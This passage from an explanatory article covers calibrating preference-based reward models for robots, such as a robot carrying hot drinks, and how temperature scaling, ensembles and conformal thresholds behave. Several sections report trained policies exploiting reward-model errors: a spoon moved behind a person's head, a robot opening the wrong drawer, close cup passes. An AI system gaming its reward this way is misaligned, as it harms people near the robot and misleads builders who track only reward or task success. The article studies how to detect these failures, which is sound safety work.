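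| Constant | Easy pairs (people: 0.95) | Safe-versus-fast pairs (people: 0.60) | Log loss on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no correction | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.285 |
| 1.18, lowest log loss | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.278 |
| 6.02, corrects the safe-versus-fast pairs | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.520 |
| 1 for easy pairs, 6.02 for the others | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.246 |

Fitting one constant to all 1,000 pairs would give 1.18, which barely changes the safety error. Choosing the constant that minimizes ECE, as *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) does, is more misleading. In this example, with ten bins, that constant would be about 1.11. It would halve the ECE from 0.032 to 0.016, but the model would still predict 0.90 for the safe-versus-fast pairs. The ECE falls because the easy pairs become slightly underconfident, which cancels part of the overconfidence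 on the safe-versus-fast pairs in the same bin.

Dividing the reward gap by a positive constant cannot reverse a wrong ranking. If the model gives the fast pass a 0.7 probability of being preferred, but eight in ten people choose the slow one, increasing the constant moves the prediction towards 0.5 but never below it.

More flexible corrections have a similar limit. Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset, and isotonic regression, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes for language reward models, fits any curve that never decreases as the score rises. Both assign the same probability to an easy pair and a safe-versus-fast pair if the gap is the same. If the safe trajectory always comes first in the pair, an offset can turn a small gap in its favour into a probability below 0.5. But the policy trains on the reward itself, which is still higher for the safe trajectory.

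### A separate constant for each kind of pair

Fitting one constant to the easy pairs and another to the safe-versus-fast pairs corrects both groups, as the last row of the table shows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise says that, for language models, the same score can correspond to different quality in a coding answer and in creative writing, which a single fitted curve can't capture.

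The robot then has to identify the kind of pair. For the cup, that means measuring clearance, so the correction is only as accurate as the clearance estimate. A hundred pairs are also too few to estimate the second constant precisely. The 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.50 to 0.70, which corresponds to constants from about 3 to more than 100.

Separate constants also make the scores inconsistent. Suppose one scene includes a safe delivery, a fast delivery and a dropped cup. The raw gap is 2.94 between the safe delivery and the drop and 2.44 between the two deliveries, so it is 0.50 between the fast delivery and the drop. The correction reduces the gap between the deliveries to 0.41. Adding 0.50 then gives a gap of 0.91 between the safe delivery and the drop, but comparing them directly still gives 2.94. No single reward produces all three corrected probabilities, so a policy can't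 train on them as a reward, though they can still be useful for deciding when to ask for help or which pair to label next.

### Training again with soft labels

Retraining can correct the reward itself. If six in ten annotators choose the slow pass, the builder can label the pair 0.6 instead of recording one annotator's choice as a 1. The reward gap that best fits this label is 0.41, and the best gap can be much larger for an easy pair. New labels can also reverse a ranking, which rescaling by a positive constant cannot do, but they will reverse it in the wrong direction if most people prefer the dangerous pass.

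A small group of annotators may still all agree by chance. A simple remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side, which turns a 3–0 vote into a label of 0.8.

In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) apply a related idea to whole trajectories. They point out that standard training treats a trajectory that won its only comparison much like one that has won many. They add a prior, a starting belief about each trajectory's chance of beating an average one. The prior is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of earlier wins and losses.

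Suppose every comparison is against an average trajectory with a reward of zero, and the prior is worth one win and one loss. A trajectory that has won its only comparison gets a 2/3 chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward of 0.69. One that has won all 20 of its comparisons gets 21/22, or a reward of 3.04. Without the prior, both rewards would be infinite. In the actual method, a network learns the prior from the preference dataset, so the same votes count twice, which might make the model more confident than it should be.

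Xu's group then train a second model to output a distribution of rewards, and train a policy to maximise the average of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average. They report better policy performance than other methods on maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst cases, but these results don't measure calibration.

A policy that avoids uncertainty also avoids behavior that people have rarely compared, even though that behavior may not be dangerous. If a cup dataset contains many fast, close passes and only a few slow, wide ones, the policy might choose the close pass.

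### Ensembles and reward distributions

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. This helps when the models disagree for lack of data, but not when they all make the same mistake, for example because the clearance isn't visible in any training video.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a reward model for robot manipulation that estimates its own uncertainty. The method transfers preference labels from one simulated task to another by matching similar trajectories, which produces some wrong labels. To reduce their effect, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each reward. The paper reports good policies when human labels are scarce, but this again measures what the policy achieves. A reward model that outputs a variance can still give probabilities that don't match people's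 choices.

The 2026 work on a small quadrotor, by Merk, Geles and colleagues, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, puts the uncertainty directly into the preference probability. Five networks predict the reward at each step. Their mean and standard deviation define a bell-shaped distribution, and the means and variances add up over the trajectory. The probability of a choice is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

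where $m$ is the mean return, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic function. The same difference in returns gives a probability closer to 0.5 when the networks disagree more.

Adding the variances assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but a network that undervalues clearance will probably do so at every step. Suppose two trajectories have 25 steps each, their mean returns differ by 1, and the standard deviation at each step is 0.2. The formula gives a probability of 0.76, but if the errors within each trajectory were fully correlated, the probability would be 0.56. A model that uses the formula could therefore be quite overconfident even though it represents uncertainty explicitly.

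Merk and colleagues report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained on a hand-designed reward, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. The task was a repeated loop in simulation, with 1,000 labels that a program generated from the hand-designed reward. The average scores were 382 and 239, but the standard deviations were 81 and 158, from only three training runs each. Changing the probability formula alone raised the score from 239 to 281, a small difference given that spread. Most of the gain came after they added a bonus for uncertain states and reset the worst network at each retraining.

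These percentages measure flight performance, not calibration. They also use the hand-designed reward as the standard, and a human annotator agreed with that reward on only 60.7% of the pairs where the annotator had a preference. The bonus would also be a poor fit for the hot-drink robot, because it encourages the policy to visit states where the networks disagree, which might include a rarely tried path near someone's face.

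Zhou and Biyik, whose comparison included an ensemble, did measure calibration. For language models, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained to output a distribution over quality ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for the baseline, and that accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. But that ECE compares predicted quality levels (bad, normal and good) with checked labels, whereas a robot builder needs to compare predicted choices with actual ones.

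### When the scale changes what the robot does

Dividing every reward by 6 doesn't change which policy maximises the learned return, but it matters once something else enters the calculation.

The first case is a sum of two rewards. Lin and Brown combine a task reward and a learned reward with a weight $\omega$:

$$r = (1-\omega)\, r_{\text{task}} + \omega\, \hat{r}$$

They note that $\omega$ needs careful tuning, especially when the two rewards have very different scales. Suppose the task reward gives the fast cup pass 1 more than the slow one, and the learned reward gives the slow pass 2.44 more. With equal weights, the slow pass has the higher total reward. Temperature scaling with a $T$ of 6.0 corrects the probabilities but reduces the learned advantage to 0.41, so the fast pass now has the higher total and the robot becomes more dangerous. To keep it on the slow pass, the builder would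 have to set $\omega$ above 0.71, rather than above 0.29 as before.

A similar problem arises when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is common when fine-tuning a robot that already works. The best policy then reweights the reference policy's trajectories:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy takes the two passes equally often and $\lambda$ is 1, the overconfident reward leads to the slow pass 92% of the time, and the corrected one only 60% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model of divided annotators therefore gives a robot that passes too close four times in ten.

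Scale affects training in practice too. *AWLS* (2026) trained policies on four simulated manipulation tasks, giving more weight to actions with a larger advantage. As the strength of the weighting changed, the success rate stayed between about 58% and 62% with advantages scaled to between 0 and 1, but ranged from about 37% to 49% with raw advantages.

Thresholds also depend on the scale of the probabilities. A robot that asks for help when the probability is below 0.8 would go ahead at 0.92 but ask for help at 0.60. Likewise, a builder who labels only pairs with predictions below 0.9 would skip all the safe-versus-fast pairs if they used the uncorrected model.

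But rescaling the probabilities doesn't help when the model scores failures higher than successes. Robometer's published training recipe ends an episode once the predicted success probability exceeds 0.6. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on a robot that had to open the middle one of several drawers. The probability exceeded 0.6 in 73% of successful executions, but in 89% of those where the robot opened the wrong drawer. Rescaling is equivalent to moving the threshold, so it can't make the wrong drawer score lower than the right one.

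### Why policy training finds the reward's errors

Policy training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 equally good movements, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring movement will be overrated by about 3.2 on average, even though the average error across all 1,000 is close to zero. Testing the model on randomly chosen movements would show that small average error, but not the large error in the movement the policy selects.

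*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation of this kind is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof doesn't determine how much damage to expect in a particular task.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the classic experiments, reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task, labelled using a known true reward, and then trained policies on the learned rewards.

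| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave these poor policies higher scores than the good ones, so the fault was in the reward, not the training algorithm. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training executions. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a shorter distance. The policy then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. A cup dataset might have a similar gap if every recorded pass goes in front of the person.

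Tien and colleagues also removed information about the food from the reward model's input. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the input included that information. Random errors in the labels harmed the policy similarly without lowering test accuracy. The study measured accuracy rather than calibration, but a calibration test on the same held-out pairs would also have missed behaviour that those pairs didn't contain.

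Newer results show the problem in manipulation. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model's rewards to train a policy for nut assembly. The policy collected more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. This failure is at least easy to detect, because the success rate stays at zero.

In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues describe a failure that is easier to miss. They trained a policy on Robometer's scores for the drawer task. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of executions that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and to 10.0% after training on task completion.

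Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because its AUC for distinguishing successes from all failures was 0.85. Its AUC for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54. The overall AUC was high despite this weakness because in most failures the robot had hardly done anything, which made them easy to recognise.

The formula for the best penalised policy explains why both outcomes became more common. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is above the average of the executions it can replace. It doesn't have to outscore success. The same could happen with the cup. Suppose the initial policy delivers it safely 20% of the time, delivers it too close to the person 15% of the time and otherwise fails. With $\lambda$ at 0.2 and the scores in the table, the formula gives these results:

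| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe delivery | 0.64 | 20% | 50% |
| Delivery too close to the person | 0.61 | 15% | 32% |
| No delivery | 0.20 | 65% | 18% |

Although the reward model ranks the safe delivery first, the policy passes too close more than twice as often after training as before. Task completion rises from 35% to 82%, so a builder who tracks only that measure would miss the increase in close passes.

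A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy may not solve this. In *CriticHack*, training more gently only slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures. Tien's group added a penalty based on a network trained to recognise unfamiliar behaviour, and the policy exploited that penalty too.

Luo and colleagues found a fix for the problem they reported. After each simulated execution, they returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored those instead. Wrong-drawer failures then stayed close to their original level. The fix works because it removes the score the robot earned by moving the wrong object. A close cup pass moves no wrong object, so the fix wouldn't remove its score.

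### Sampling, relabelling and testing again

The builder can check whether the reward favors a bad outcome before training the policy. Luo's group run the initial policy, label each outcome, score every execution and see whether the bad outcome scores above the executions it could replace. This check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It needed 120 to 512 executions, whereas one training run used 5,040. For the hot-drink robot, the bad outcome would be a delivery that breaks the clearance rule.

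That check covers only what the initial policy already does, so the builder also has to test during and after training:

1. Pause training at a checkpoint and freeze the policy, the reward model and any fitted constants.
2. Run the policy in scenes set aside for testing, in simulation or with cold water and a mannequin, and keep a random sample of the executions. Collect the highest-scoring ones separately, since they are the most likely to reveal an exploited error but are not typical.
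3. Label each execution with the written safety requirement and record whether it completed the task.
4. Pair new executions with each other and with old ones, and ask several people the same question as before.
5. Repeat the separation and calibration tests for each kind of pair, before refitting anything.
6. If a test fails, collect more executions in other scenes, use their labels to retrain the reward model or refit the constants, and return to the last checkpoint that passed. Then test again with new executions.

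The old test pairs are worth keeping because training on new labels can make previously correct predictions wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that scores drift as a policy improves, so a constant from an earlier checkpoint may no longer fit.

The number of executions limits what the test can establish. If 300 independent executions contain no violation, the builder can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. With 30, the upper bound is about 10%, which is far too high for a robot carrying hot drinks past people.

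Repeating the loop doesn't guarantee success. In each round, Tien's group sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included at least one of them, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is a good reason to judge each round by the safety of the new executions rather than the reward model's accuracy.

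### What a conformal threshold can guarantee

A robot that stops and asks for help needs a score below which it won't proceed. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from past examples, and its guarantee doesn't require an accurate reward model. Suppose the builder has 99 proposed movements that break the clearance rule and wants the robot to accept at most 5% of such movements. The builder sorts their scores from lowest to highest and lets the robot proceed only when a new movement scores above the 95th. If the next unsafe movement comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking, and only five of those are above the threshold.

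Only the order of the scores matters, so temperature scaling makes no difference here. If the reward model is poor, the threshold will be high and the robot will ask for help constantly.

The guarantee limits the share of unsafe proposed movements that the robot executes, not the share of executed movements that are unsafe. If half of all proposals are unsafe, and the robot executes 5% of those and 20% of the safe ones, one in five executed movements is unsafe. The 5% is also an average. With 99 examples, the true rate for a particular threshold could easily be from 2% to 10%, and it could be higher in some kitchens than in others.

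Choosing among candidate movements also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes the threshold. If the robot proposes ten unsafe movements and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 40% of the time. The builder should therefore set the threshold using the movements the robot would select.

A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average of a loss that the builder defines, such as 1 for each execution in which the robot proceeds and breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise. To keep this average at or below 1%, the builder can choose a threshold that would have let through at most two violations in 299 executions. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) use a version of this method to adjust a robot's safety margin around pedestrians. They report fewer collisions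 than with the methods they compared it to, but for navigation rather than manipulation.

All these guarantees need an assumption that links past examples to new ones. This is usually exchangeability, which means that the examples are equally likely to come in any order. Successive time steps in one execution aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the last, so it is safer to count a whole execution as one example. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update also breaks exchangeability between executions, because the new policy produces trajectories from a different distribution.

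*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on the damage. If the guaranteed error rate was $\epsilon$ with $N$ examples, the new limit is

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2)$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. With 99 examples and a 5% limit, a distance of 0.02 raises the limit to about 9%, and a distance of 0.1 raises it to about 24%. The real error rate may be lower, but it is no longer guaranteed to be. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward could move much further than that.

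Some methods try to keep the guarantee valid when the policy is updated. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* widens the safety margin by a bound on how much the policy change can affect other agents, so the builder needs such a bound. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights old data to match the new policy and assumes there is a safe policy to start from. Its weights are hard to calculate when the robot has many joints or works from images. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) adds that reweighting each example separately doesn't account for how each new policy depends on earlier data.

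For a robot arm, it is simpler to finish training, freeze the policy and collect new examples from it before setting the threshold. If the policy is fairly safe by then, unsafe examples will be scarce. At a 2% violation rate, finding 99 unsafe examples takes about 5,000 executions. Conformal risk control can use the safe executions as well as the unsafe ones, so it is probably more practical at that stage. Any later update to the policy requires a new set of executions.
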